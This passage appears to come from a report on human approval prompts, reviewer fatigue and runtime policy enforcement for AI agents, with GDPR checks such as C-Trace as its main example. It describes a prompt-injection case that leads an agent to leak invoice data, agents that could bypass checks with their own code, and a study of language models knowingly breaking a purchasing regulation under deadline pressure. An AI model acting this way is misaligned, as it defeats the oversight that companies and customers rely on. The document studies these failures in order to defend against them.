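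The information a reviewer sees makes a large difference. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 volunteers who made 960 decisions. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the agent copy the rows. Each group of 20 volunteers saw a different version of the request.

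| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's restrictions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

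Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The organised version did better than the log by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so organising the information may have had no effect. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, which would be a poor result for a company's only control. The Global Privacy Assembly, an association of data-protection authorities, holds that an overseer needs access to all information relevant to the decision, and warns that oversight cannot make up for a badly designed system (Global Privacy Assembly, 2025).

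Real approval prompts often fall short of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

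The other weakness of approval prompts is their volume. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, and a retailer's finance staff would probably be more careful. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although people who reached 50 prompts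 may have been faster and less careful from the start.

Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents' code may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of it with fewer comments.

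If reviewers tire, asking them to review every action can be less safe than asking them to review fewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose reliability falls after 25 reviews. In the simulation, 42% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent 64% of all actions to the reviewer, and 57% got through when it sent every action. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, but the studies of real people make that assumption plausible.

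The agent should ask for approval less often and show more information each time. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people pay attention when a decision seems to matter. IMDA proposes reserving approval checkpoints for significant steps, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly auditing whether human oversight still works. Suppose the retailer's agent pays 400 refunds a day and 5% exceed €200. At about 33 seconds each, the time people took with Hossain and colleagues' organised display, approving every refund would take almost four hours a day, while approving only the 20 large ones would take 11 minutes.

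### Sorting the duties of the retailer's agent

The table applies these ideas to the customer-service agent. It includes two rules that the retailer set for itself, because companies usually enforce their own rules with the same software.

| Duty or rule | Main type of control | How the retailer could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell EU customers that they are dealing with AI | Design | A fixed statement before the first reply |
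| Stay outside Colorado's rules on lending decisions | Design | No tool for deciding who may pay in instalments |
| Delete customer data when the retailer no longer needs it | Design and audit | A scheduled deletion program, with a search for overdue records |
| Send marketing email only with the consent that local law requires | Runtime | A check of the customer's consent record before each email |
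| Tell Quebec customers when a refund decision was fully automated | Runtime | Software that releases the decision only with the notice attached |
| Send no marketing in a run that has opened a complaint (company rule) | Runtime | A program that remembers whether the agent has opened a complaint |
| Get approval for refunds above €200 (company rule) | Runtime and human review | Software that holds the payment, and an employee who decides |
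| Let Quebec customers put their case to an employee | Human review | A named employee with the power to change the decision |
| Pay the refunds that customers are legally owed | Human review and audit | An employee for disputed cases, and a monthly sample of the rest |
| Support staff's AI literacy | Audit | A yearly check of training records |

Four of the ten entries use runtime enforcement, and as written, only the complaint rule depends on the agent's earlier steps. The retailer made that rule itself and could replace it by splitting the agent in two. The consent check needs the email and the customer's record, but not the earlier steps. For this agent, the law gives good reasons to check certain actions before they happen, but little reason to track the whole sequence of steps.

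An agent that may refund up to €200 without approval could still pay €150 twice for the same order, whether by mistake or because a customer talked it into a second payment. Checking each payment separately would allow both. To prevent this, the retailer needs a running total for each order, including payments from earlier runs, so the refund limit depends on history too. Ray's theory covers such limits, using the example of a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. They are enforceable because the total never falls and the program can refuse the payment that would exceed the cap.

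The recruitment agent would need a different mix of controls. The people who design and audit it must judge whether its rankings are fair, and trained staff must meet the applicants' rights to an explanation and a human review. Runtime software can still hold each rejection until a manager has read the file. The log should record how long the manager had the file open, because a hundred approvals at four seconds each would show that the manager was no longer properly reviewing the rejections.

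## Writing legal rules as automatic checks on an agent's actions

To enforce a rule while an agent runs, a company needs the rule written in a language that a computer can evaluate, which engineers call policy-as-code. A €200 refund limit takes one line, but GDPR rules are harder to write because they depend on consent, purpose and necessity, and an agent's chat messages and tool calls aren't labelled with that information. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes C-Trace, a system that adds the labels and then checks four GDPR principles before each step takes effect. The paper's main example is a retailer's customer-service agent that looks up orders, pays refunds and can send marketing email.

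### Turning a conversation into a record

C-Trace records each run as a numbered list of events. Each event is a user message, an agent reply, a tool call, a tool result, a consent or an erasure request, and it gets two labels. The first lists the categories of personal data in the event, such as email address or date of birth. A program finds these categories by looking for patterns in the text. The second label lists the purposes the event serves.

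The purposes come mainly from the session policy, a short file in which the company declares what it uses data for and ties each tool to a purpose. The retail agent has three declared purposes. Support covers look-ups, refunds and service notices. Sales covers new orders, and marketing covers promotional email. Support and sales may use an email address and an order number, but marketing may use only the email address. If a request names another purpose, C-Trace adds it to the label too.

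A consent event can come only from the application's own opt-in form or consent records. A customer's chat message saying they have agreed to marketing does not count, which is sensible because anyone could make that claim in a chat.

### The four rules

Let *e*ᵢ be the *i*-th event, C(*e*ᵢ) its data categories and Π(*e*ᵢ) its purposes. D is the set of declared purposes, and N(*p*) is the data the policy treats as necessary for purpose *p*. L is the set of purposes that rest on the company's "legitimate interests", a legal basis in the GDPR that doesn't require consent. A dot stands for any value.

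| Principle | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | If C(*e*ᵢ) is not empty, then for every *p* in Π(*e*ᵢ) outside L there is a *j* < *i* with *e*ⱼ = Consent(·, *p*, yes) | The agent may not use personal data for a purpose that needs consent until the record contains a consent for that purpose |
| Purpose limitation | Π(*e*ᵢ) ⊆ D | Every purpose must be one that the company declared |
| Data minimisation | If *e*ᵢ is a tool call, C(*e*ᵢ) ⊆ the union of N(*p*) over all *p* in Π(*e*ᵢ) | A tool call may carry only data that at least one of its purposes needs |
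| Erasure | If *e*ᵢ = Erasure(·, *s*) and *j* > *i*, then *e*ⱼ does not disclose *s* | After an erasure request, the agent may not disclose that person's identifier again |

As written, only the consent and erasure rules depend on what happened earlier in the dialogue, although Kahani and colleagues describe all four principles that way. The other two rules depend only on the current event and the policy file, so a program that checked each tool call on its own could enforce them.

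### One blocked marketing email

In the running example, a customer identifies an order and gets a refund in seven events. The agent's look-up includes an email address and an order number, to be used for support. It passes every rule because support counts as a legitimate interest, the company has declared it, and both pieces of data are on its list.

In event 8, the customer claims to have agreed to marketing the day before and asks the agent to sign them up. The agent proposes event 9, a call to the marketing email tool. C-Trace labels the call with the data category "email address" and the purpose "marketing". The call satisfies three of the rules because the company has declared marketing as a purpose, an email address is necessary for it, and nobody has asked for erasure. The consent rule requires an earlier consent to marketing, and C-Trace finds none in events 1 to 8. It blocks the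 call before it reaches the email platform and logs the rule, event number, data category and decision.

The customer may have opted in yesterday, as they said. If the opt-in is in the retailer's consent records, the application has to load it into the record before the check runs, or C-Trace will block a lawful email. The application also has to load any erasure request from an earlier conversation.

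When C-Trace blocks a call, it keeps two records of the run. The agent and later checks use the accepted record, which leaves out the blocked call. The audit record keeps everything, including blocked calls, for a compliance reviewer.

### Where the check sits and what it can do

C-Trace runs inside the loop that operates the agent, between the agent and both its language model and its tools. It can forward an event, block it, or redact it, for instance by removing a date of birth from an order look-up and then checking what remains.

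It cannot refer a decision to a person, whereas the engine that Kaptein and colleagues propose can pause a task for approval and resume it later. Referring the decision to an employee would help if a customer wanted the retailer to erase an invoice that tax law might require it to keep, but not with the marketing email, since an employee can't consent on the customer's behalf.

The check also has to be unavoidable. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish an engine that the agent consults voluntarily, and may skip, from one that every action must pass through. Only the second kind enforces the rules. Some vendors supply logs of their agents' actions but no way for a customer to intercept those actions. A retailer using such a vendor could check the agent only after it had acted, so it should find this out before signing the contract. Agents that write and run their own code might also bypass the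 check, because the code could contact the email platform directly. A better rule would not prevent this, so the code itself has to be restricted or isolated.

The system also needs a default for uncertain verdicts. If the engine fails or takes too long, Kaptein and colleagues would block the action wherever the law requires a guarantee. Kahani and colleagues suggest the same for high-risk data that the labelling program can't classify with confidence. Blocking a marketing email does little harm, but blocking a refund that the customer is legally owed may itself lead to a breach if nobody reviews the case, so the retailer would do better to send doubtful refunds to an employee.

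### What the tests found

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents: the retail agent, an airline's customer-service agent, an agent with access to patient records, and one that helps a bank check new customers' identities. They gave each agent 400 adversarial dialogues, 100 for each of the four rules. A program produced half of these by rewording a few basic requests in many styles. The other half began with text from public collections of attack prompts and then named the tool to use. Each agent also received 50 ordinary dialogues and 50 in which the customer volunteered sensitive data for a legitimate reason.

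All four agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, which the researchers set not to refuse requests so that the results would measure only the check, not the model's own caution. A separate program counted an attack as successful if the forbidden action appeared in the accepted record.

The comparison included two filters that ignore history. One blocks any tool call that contains data from a fixed list of categories, such as health or payment data. The other is Presidio, Microsoft's detector of personal information. These are the results for the retail agent, averaged over the two sources of attacks.

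| Defence | Marketing without consent | Undeclared purpose | Unneeded data | Disclosure after erasure | Ordinary dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 59% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Fixed list | 100% | 58% | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Presidio | 98% | 49% | 15% | 50% | 2% |
| C-Trace, perfect labels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The filters can't stop the unauthorised marketing because an email address in an email looks normal. The fixed list also blocked 98% of the bank agent's ordinary dialogues, because identity checks need the data the list forbids.

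However, C-Trace had the history of the run and the company's policy file, while the filters had neither. The policy file alone should be enough to catch undeclared purposes and unneeded data, though history clearly matters for consent and erasure. The researchers did not test a filter that had the file but no history, so the comparison overstates how much of the improvement comes from history.

With perfect labels, C-Trace stopped every violation on all four agents, but Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that the test's design guarantees this result. The program that scores the attacks reads the same labelled record and policy as the check. If the labelling missed an address that the agent had written in an unusual way, neither program would count a disclosure. The result shows that the software applies its four rules correctly, but not that it would catch every GDPR violation in a real shop.

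### What labelling errors would cost per day

To test the effect of imperfect labels, the researchers hid each data category from the check with a probability of 10%. The check then missed up to 12% of the real violations, with the highest rate for disclosure after erasure by the medical agent. For the retail agent, the highest rate was 5%, for consent violations. The consent rule applies only to events that carry personal data, so the check doesn't require consent for a marketing email whose address has lost its label. The retailer could avoid this failure by attaching the label to the email tool itself, since every email needs an address.

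In a separate test, the researchers added wrong categories at the same 10% rate. C-Trace then flagged 16% of ordinary dialogues with the retail agent, 8% with the airline agent, 2% with the medical agent and none with the bank agent. The rates probably differ because the retail agent is allowed to use only an email address and an order number for support, so almost any wrong label looks like unneeded data, while the bank agent is allowed to use most categories. A strict data policy therefore needs more accurate labelling than a loose one.

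Suppose the retailer's agent has 1,000 ordinary conversations a day. At a 16% false-alarm rate, C-Trace would flag 160 of them. That rate comes from 8 of 50 dialogues, so the 95% interval runs from about 80 to 290 a day. If an employee needed 33 seconds for each review, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the best display, 160 reviews would take about an hour and a half. If ten more conversations a day involved marketing without consent, C-Trace would catch nine or ten of them at a 5% miss rate, and about 17 of every 18 alarms would be false. An employee who sees so many false alarms may well stop reading them closely.

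Both rates depend on how often the labelling program is wrong. The researchers call a 10% loss of labels realistic, but they did not measure a real classifier. With a 25% loss, the checks missed up to 33% of violations and flagged up to 24% of ordinary dialogues. The purpose rule still missed no violations because the researchers never altered the purpose labels. In practice, the purpose label might be wrong if an agent used a support tool for marketing.

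### Whether the rules match the law

Kahani and colleagues also asked a language model to judge 251 of the violations against the relevant GDPR articles, without seeing the rules. The model agreed that there was a violation in 88% of cases, with agreement at 100% for erasure, 99% for data minimisation and 91% for purpose limitation, but only 71% for consent.

The researchers attribute this to real ambiguity about when a support channel needs consent for another use. The judge was again GPT-4o mini, not a lawyer, so some of the disagreement may come from its mistakes. Still, the consent rule, which blocks the marketing email, has the weakest support. Kahani and colleagues describe their rules as "one reasonable reading" of the GDPR and let companies replace them.

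### Languages for writing the rules

C-Trace has three versions. The one that runs alongside the agent is written in Python, a general programming language, and the other two use specialised policy languages, one based on temporal logic and the other called Rego. The Python version agreed with the temporal-logic version on all 400 test records that the researchers compared, and with the Rego version on all 720. Translation errors between the languages are therefore unlikely, but all three versions would share any misreading of the law, so comparing them would not reveal it.

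| Language | Form of a rule | Can it use earlier steps? | What happens on a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rego | Conditions on a structured document | Only if the document includes them | Returns a decision for other software to carry out |
| Temporal logic | A formula about events, people, data and time | Yes, including deadlines | A monitor reports it, or an enforcer acts |
| AgentSpec | A trigger, a check and a response | Only through custom-written checks | Ask the user, have the model re-examine the step, run a set action, or stop |
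| Policy Cards | A structured file of rules, exceptions and logging duties | Only through summary fields, such as payments in the last hour | Deny or escalate |

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a program that many companies use to authorise requests between pieces of software. Rego has no memory between requests, so the Rego version of C-Trace submits the whole record of the run each time. This suits an auditor who wants to recheck a stored run with standard tools.

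Temporal logic adds operators for time, such as ONCE (at some point up to now) and EVENTUALLY (now or later). Arfelt, Basin and Debois, in *Monitoring the GDPR*, use it for the right of access:

access request(*person*) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0, 30 days] grant access(*person*).

This is a duty to act by a deadline, which none of C-Trace's four rules can express.

AgentSpec is easier to read. In one example from *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), the trigger is a money transfer, the check is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A manager could follow that without training. But a programmer has to write the function that decides who counts as family, and a mistake there would not be visible in the rule. The language also has no operators for order or time, so any check of earlier steps has to be written inside such a function.

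*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file that contains an agent's rules, the jurisdictions they cover, the evidence to log, and references to the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. One sample card governs a British bank's payment agent. It allows payments of up to £2,000 to known recipients if several risk checks pass, and refers first payments of £1,000 or more to a person. It denies any payment if the customer's identity check has not succeeded.

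The rules printed for this card leave gaps. A low-risk first payment of £500 is not allowed, because the recipient is new, but no rule escalates or denies it either. Nor does any rule cover a low-risk £5,000 payment to a known recipient. Rules can also overlap. A payment that meets every condition for approval must still go to a person if the location data doesn't match. The full card may resolve these cases, but the automatic checks that Mavračić lists cover formats, dates and consistency between sections, not whether every payment falls under exactly one rule. A company needs a default for actions that no rule covers and an order of precedence for rules that overlap.

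Newer languages focus on the history of an agent's run. *VIGIL* (2026) keeps the familiar form of an access rule but applies it to the whole run. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) can trace data to its source through any number of steps, even when it passes between agents. That would suit a retailer that uses separate agents for complaints and marketing but lets them exchange messages.

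*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language models can turn policies written in ordinary language into formal rules. Wang and colleagues tested rules drafted by o1, an OpenAI model. For household robots, 96% of what the rules flagged was hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards. For self-driving cars, the rules prevented law-breaking in five of eight scenarios. A reviewer can spot a wrong rule by reading the draft, but not a missing one, so a company that uses such drafts should compare them with its list of obligations.

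### Who may change the rules

Mavračić proposes that compliance specialists write the rules and engineers deploy them, so that engineers don't have to interpret the law. Every change creates a new version that needs approval. Each exception records who approved it and expires. In a sample card for a medical agent, a remote clinic can depart from the normal rules for 12 hours if two people approve.

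C-Trace keeps its policy file separate from the program, so a company can adapt it to a new task by editing only that file. But if someone added "date of birth" to the data listed as necessary for support, that small edit would remove a legal protection, and the check would still report full compliance. The company should therefore control the file as strictly as its payment system, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

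Mavračić also expects agents to read and enforce their own cards. By Kaptein and colleagues' standard, this is voluntary compliance because it relies on the agent to stop itself. A gateway outside the agent must still apply the card.

Kaptein and colleagues suggest using templates to write the rules. A compliance officer might choose "approval required before this type of action" and fill in the action and the threshold. A new rule should first run in a flag-only mode, which logs the actions it would have blocked but lets them proceed. Before customers notice any change, a week in this mode would show the retailer whether the figure of 160 flags a day is realistic.

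### What gets lost between the law and the code

C-Trace's consent rule is stricter than EU law in one respect. EU law allows companies to send marketing emails to existing customers without consent under certain conditions, and Bird & Bird's *Understanding soft opt-in* lists four. The company must have obtained the address in the course of a sale, the email must promote the company's own similar products or services, the customer must have had a chance to object, and every email must offer a way to unsubscribe. C-Trace would block an email that meets all four conditions because the record contains no consent.

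The retailer could add the exception to the rule. Its databases can show where an address came from and whether the customer had a chance to object, and a program can look for the unsubscribe link. "Similar" is harder to check, because somebody has to decide whether, for example, a raincoat is similar to a tent and record the answer in a list of product groups.

The exception comes from the ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law on electronic communications, not from the GDPR. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the EU's Court of Justice held in *Inteligo Media* (November 2025) that the directive's provisions apply instead of the GDPR's where both address the same topic. So C-Trace takes its rule for marketing email from the wrong law, although both laws give the same result in the ordinary case where consent is necessary and missing.

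In other respects the consent rule is too lenient. Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, but any earlier consent in the record satisfies C-Trace's formula, even if it was later withdrawn. Arfelt and colleagues handle withdrawal with the operator SINCE, which allows the company to use the data if the person has consented and has not revoked that consent since. The dot in C-Trace's formula also matches any person, so anyone's consent satisfies the rule. This is harmless when a customer discusses their own order, but not when the agent emails the recipient of a gift.

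Arfelt and colleagues' version formalises the same few articles as C-Trace and covers something C-Trace leaves out, but it has omissions too. *Consent verification monitoring* (2022) points out that their version omits the purpose of the consent, which C-Trace includes, and that it always applies a withdrawal to data the company has already collected.

The erasure rule covers only part of the right to erasure. It stops the agent from disclosing the person's identifier, but the company could keep the data for years without breaking the rule. Arfelt and colleagues add a formula that requires deletion within 30 days. Neither version includes the exceptions in Article 17(3), such as when the law requires the company to keep the data. Kahani and colleagues say that a company can add these exceptions purpose by purpose, while Arfelt and colleagues leave them to human judgement.

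Some principles can't be translated directly into automatic checks. Arfelt and colleagues tried to write data minimisation as a rule that a company must eventually use whatever data it collects. But an airline that asks for an emergency contact hopes never to use it, and because the rule sets no deadline, no one can show that a company has broken it. C-Trace avoids these problems by using a list of necessary data. A person still has to judge what is necessary, but only once, when writing the list, which the program then applies to every customer.

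Balancing tests raise the same difficulty. A company that relies on legitimate interests has to weigh them against the interests and rights of the people concerned. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes balancing and proportionality as how the law settles conflicts between values, and notes that AI developers' own rules largely lack an equivalent. C-Trace reduces this weighing to checking whether a purpose is on the list L. Mavračić suggests giving some obligations a higher priority than others, but a fixed ranking, unlike weighing, gives the same answer however small one interest is and however large the other.

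A program can also apply rules too literally. Arfelt and colleagues ran their formulas on a grant-making foundation's log and found 17 violations. In one, staff had merely recorded a final payment after marking the file as complete. Eight others involved withdrawn applications that the foundation had never deleted. The formulas flag all of these in the same way, so a person has to decide which ones matter.

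### Getting lawyers and engineers to check each other

Legal review alone does not catch these problems. Hublet and colleagues examined DAPRECO, the most extensive formal version of the GDPR, with 966 formulas. Article 7(1) requires a company to be able to demonstrate consent. Legal experts had validated DAPRECO's version of this article, yet it imposed the duty only if the person gave consent at the same moment as the company used the data. Adding ONCE before the consent corrected the timing. The researchers found many other problems, including undefined terms. They suspect that the experts missed the errors because the notation for time was too complicated.

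Hublet and colleagues propose instead that a lawyer and an engineer write each rule together. The two first agree on a list of events and define each in plain language, so that "consent" means the same in the software as in the law. They then write the rule and check that both understand it. Next, the engineer establishes which actions the system can report, prevent or cause, and a program tests whether the rule is enforceable with those powers. If it isn't, they extend the powers or revise the rule. The researchers had no lawyer for their own trial, so the method still needs a proper test. It seems well worth the time for a rule like the one on marketing email, where the disagreements are about meaning rather than programming.

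### Choosing the rules when several jurisdictions are involved

These checks assume that the company knows whose law to apply. Suppose the retailer's branch in Lyon runs its email campaigns, the customer lives in Denver, and the email platform stores its data in Virginia. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) applies to the Denver customer's data because it covers processing in the context of an EU establishment's activities, wherever the processing takes place. A program that chose rules by the customer's address would miss this and apply only US law. The regulation can also apply to companies outside the EU that sell to people there.

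The retailer can handle prohibitions cautiously. Before each email, software collects the recipient's location, the branch responsible and the place of processing, and selects every set of rules that might apply. The email goes out only if all of them permit it. If a fact needed to decide whether a law applies is missing, the software assumes that it does. The worst result is an unsent advertisement. The approach fails when one law requires what another forbids, as with keeping applicants' records.

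Disputes between the retailer and a customer are harder to automate. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes which country's courts can hear a case from which country's law governs it. EU regulations determine both using factors such as a person's habitual residence, which leave judges some discretion. If a customer spends half the year in Montreal and half in Lyon, a delivery address won't settle which country's law governs the refund. A program can detect the two addresses and pass the case to a lawyer.

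A company also has to find the relevant rules when an action is described in an ordinary sentence. Open Policy Agent needs structured facts, which a person or another program has to supply. *Which Rules Matter Now?* (Nguy, 2026) proposes searching for the relevant rules before any check runs. Software converts the text of each set of rules into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and averages them into a single point. It converts the proposed action the same way and sends a reviewer every set of rules whose point is close enough to the action's.

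In Nguy's hypothetical example, an employee wants to send two weeks of customer-support transcripts to a new AI vendor. The proposal closely matches the rules on procurement, privacy, security and AI. The rules on cross-border transfers fall near the threshold because the employee didn't mention where the vendor processes data. The search misses the retention rules entirely, although the vendor will hold temporary copies. Averaging can hide a rare but important duty in this way, so Nguy insists that an empty result never counts as permission. The method has not yet been tested against simpler ways of searching.

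The retailer's agent has only a few tools, so a fixed table would probably work better. Nannini and colleagues suggest arranging an agent's possible actions in a hierarchy, so that each proposed action inherits the risks recorded for its type. Software would combine those risks with current facts, such as who the action affects, to decide how much human oversight the action needs. The retailer could record jurisdictions in the same table. "Send marketing email" would point to the consent rules of the EU, Canada and the US, and the facts of each email would determine which rules to run.

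Kurtz and Krawiecka note that the EU, the US and China make incompatible claims to regulate conduct beyond their borders, and that no international mechanism exists to resolve them. A table of rules cannot resolve these conflicts either, so the company has to choose which claim to follow, and its software can only apply that choice.

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace only under the GDPR. They note that the privacy laws of Brazil, California and Canada contain similar principles, but they did not write or test rules for any of these laws, and C-Trace has no step for choosing between legal regimes. To cover Quebec, the retailer would need such a step and a new kind of rule, because none of the four existing rules could make C-Trace hold back a fully automated refund decision until the message included the notice Quebec requires.

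## Testing whether enforcement works on agents in use

C-Trace stopped every violation in its tests when it had perfect labels, but the program that counted the violations used the same labels and policy file. Such a test can find faults in the software, but it can't measure how many unlawful emails or payments the software would prevent when real customers use the agent. Other research groups report similarly impressive percentages for other enforcement systems, but these mean very different things depending on how the researchers ran the tests.

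### What a fair test needs

Before buying an enforcement system, the retailer could copy its order database, payment service and email platform into a test environment. It could then run its customer-service agent on 1,000 past complaints with the enforcement system on, and again with it off. The agent has to be live both times because it may look for another way to pay if a refund request fails, and a test that only feeds the enforcement system a fixed list of actions would miss this. The retailer would also have to repeat each run several times, since the same agent can behave differently on the same complaint.

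Someone independent of the enforcement software then has to decide which actions broke a rule. If the retailer uses the software to judge the runs, any misreading of the law built into it will count as a success. The retailer could instead give a lawyer the finished runs in random order, without saying which had the software switched on.

The lawyer's verdicts would show what share of violations the system prevented. That number means little on its own, because a system that blocked every refund would prevent every wrongful refund. The retailer also has to count the permitted actions the system blocked, measure the delay it added, and record the hours employees spent on the cases it referred to them.

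*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) proposes similar measures for banks and adds how long a violation lasts and what share of the agents' actions is checked at all. All three authors work at the Santander banking group's AI lab and acknowledge that an institution testing its own system has an incentive to find that it works. They propose that, at a minimum, the bank register its hypotheses in advance, give regulators the raw records and let outside academics publish the results, whatever they are.

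### How agents treat a rule in their instructions

Enforcement would add little if agents reliably followed the rules in their instructions. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested whether they do with twelve language models, each playing a company's purchasing assistant in a simulated Slack workspace. The instructions told the assistant to care about cost and delivery times, and included a state regulation requiring purchases above $1,000 to come from suppliers certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard.

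An employee then asked for toner cartridges. The three uncertified suppliers charged between $2,800 and $3,100 and delivered in two or three days. The two certified ones charged $5,200 and $5,800 and took at least a week. The researchers counted a run as compliant if the assistant recommended a certified supplier. They varied the wording of the rule and the size of the fine, and ran each combination 25 times. Across all combinations, the least compliant model followed the rule 43.5% of the time and the most compliant 89.5%.

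The table gives results for half of the models. In the last column, the employee mentions an urgent deadline, and the instructions include an extra order to follow all laws whatever the user asks.

| Model | Firm rule, no fine mentioned | Firm rule, small and unlikely fine | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned | Neutral wording, small fine, deadline, order to obey the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
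| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% | 72% | 4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 40% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% | 8% |

When the rule used the word "requires" and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding a $2,400 fine that was "unlikely but possible" cut Gemini's compliance to 34%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of day-care centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. The researchers write that penalty information reduced compliance substantially in all the models, but this overstates their results, since five models stayed at 100% under the firm wording.

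Deadlines had the most consistent effect. With the neutral wording, the small fine and no extra order to obey the law, every model complied at most 9% of the time when given a deadline. Some models rarely complied in that setting even without a deadline, including Grok, which did so only 8% of the time. The extra order helped some models much more than others. Averaged over nine kinds of pressure from employees, it raised Grok's compliance by 76 percentage points and GLM's by 7.

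Okamoto and colleagues also classified the reasons the models gave for 6,743 violations. In 96% of these violations, the model mentioned the regulation and recommended the uncertified supplier anyway. A monitor that reads the agent's stated reasons could therefore flag most violations. However, the share of violations in which the model never mentioned the regulation was highest for Mistral and Qwen, two of the more compliant models.

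With 25 runs per combination, any single figure could be off by about ten points in either direction. Ten of the models have downloadable weights, and the set leaves out the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which may follow instructions more reliably. The assistants recommended a supplier but never placed an order. Still, the study shows that a sentence in the instructions can work perfectly in one test and fail once somebody mentions a deadline. The researchers conclude that companies have to monitor each transaction and should send rushed requests to a person. They did not test an enforcement program, but one could apply this rule by looking up the supplier's certificate before releasing any order above $1,000, and an employee's deadline would not affect the result.

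### Enforcement tested on invented cases

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed by researchers at the bank Barclays that tracks agents' steps and can restrict or isolate an agent that breaks a rule. In tests on 1,033 invented scenarios, the system detected 99.81% of the violations but blocked only 57.8% of the attempts. Of two alternatives that combined Open Policy Agent with ordinary monitoring tools, one detected 94% and blocked 12%, and the other detected 69% and blocked 2%.

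One of the paper's examples suggests how a system can detect nearly all violations but block far fewer. A rule requires a manager to approve every bank transfer within 60 seconds. When the agent requests a transfer, MI9 waits for the approval and reports a violation if none arrives in that time. This detects every unapproved transfer, but prevents one only if other software holds the money during those 60 seconds. A company that looked only at the detection rate could badly overestimate its protection.

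The test also involved no working agents. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and scored the results, so the numbers may partly reflect a language model's predictions of how such a system would behave. The reported false-positive rate, about 0.01%, divides false alarms by all alarms instead of by all permitted actions, so it doesn't measure how much legitimate work MI9 would interrupt.

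*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) presents a program that returns "allow", "review" or "deny" for each action an agent proposes. It allows an action only if a rule permits it and the agent supplies the right kind of evidence, such as a current, signed approval. A prohibition overrides any permission, and an action that no rule covers goes to a person. In a test on 60,000 generated cases, some with forged or outdated evidence, the program was correct 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action it should have stopped.

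This result mainly checks the program's own logic, as the researchers acknowledge, because the correct answers came from the same kind of rules that VeriWeave enforces. Their experiments that removed parts of the system have the same problem. Without the evidence check, VeriWeave wrongly allowed 28.7% of the cases, but the generated cases were designed to need that check.

Their second test is smaller but much more informative. They wrote 150 cases based on EU and Austrian law, covering public administration, company IT, and data and AI governance. Two people judged the cases separately, without seeing any program's answers. The two agreed on all 150, which suggests that the cases were clearer than many real ones. They would have allowed 80 actions, sent 20 for review and denied 50.

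VeriWeave again allowed nothing that the two reviewers would have stopped, but with only 70 such cases, the true rate of wrongful approvals could still be as high as 4%. It also sent 30 actions for review that the reviewers would have allowed. The paper reports this as 20% of all cases, but a company would care more about the share of permitted actions that were held up, which is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. If the retailer's agent took 1,000 permitted actions a day and VeriWeave held up the same share, employees would have 375 needless reviews to do each day. At 33 seconds per review, the time that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took, that is almost three and a half hours of work.

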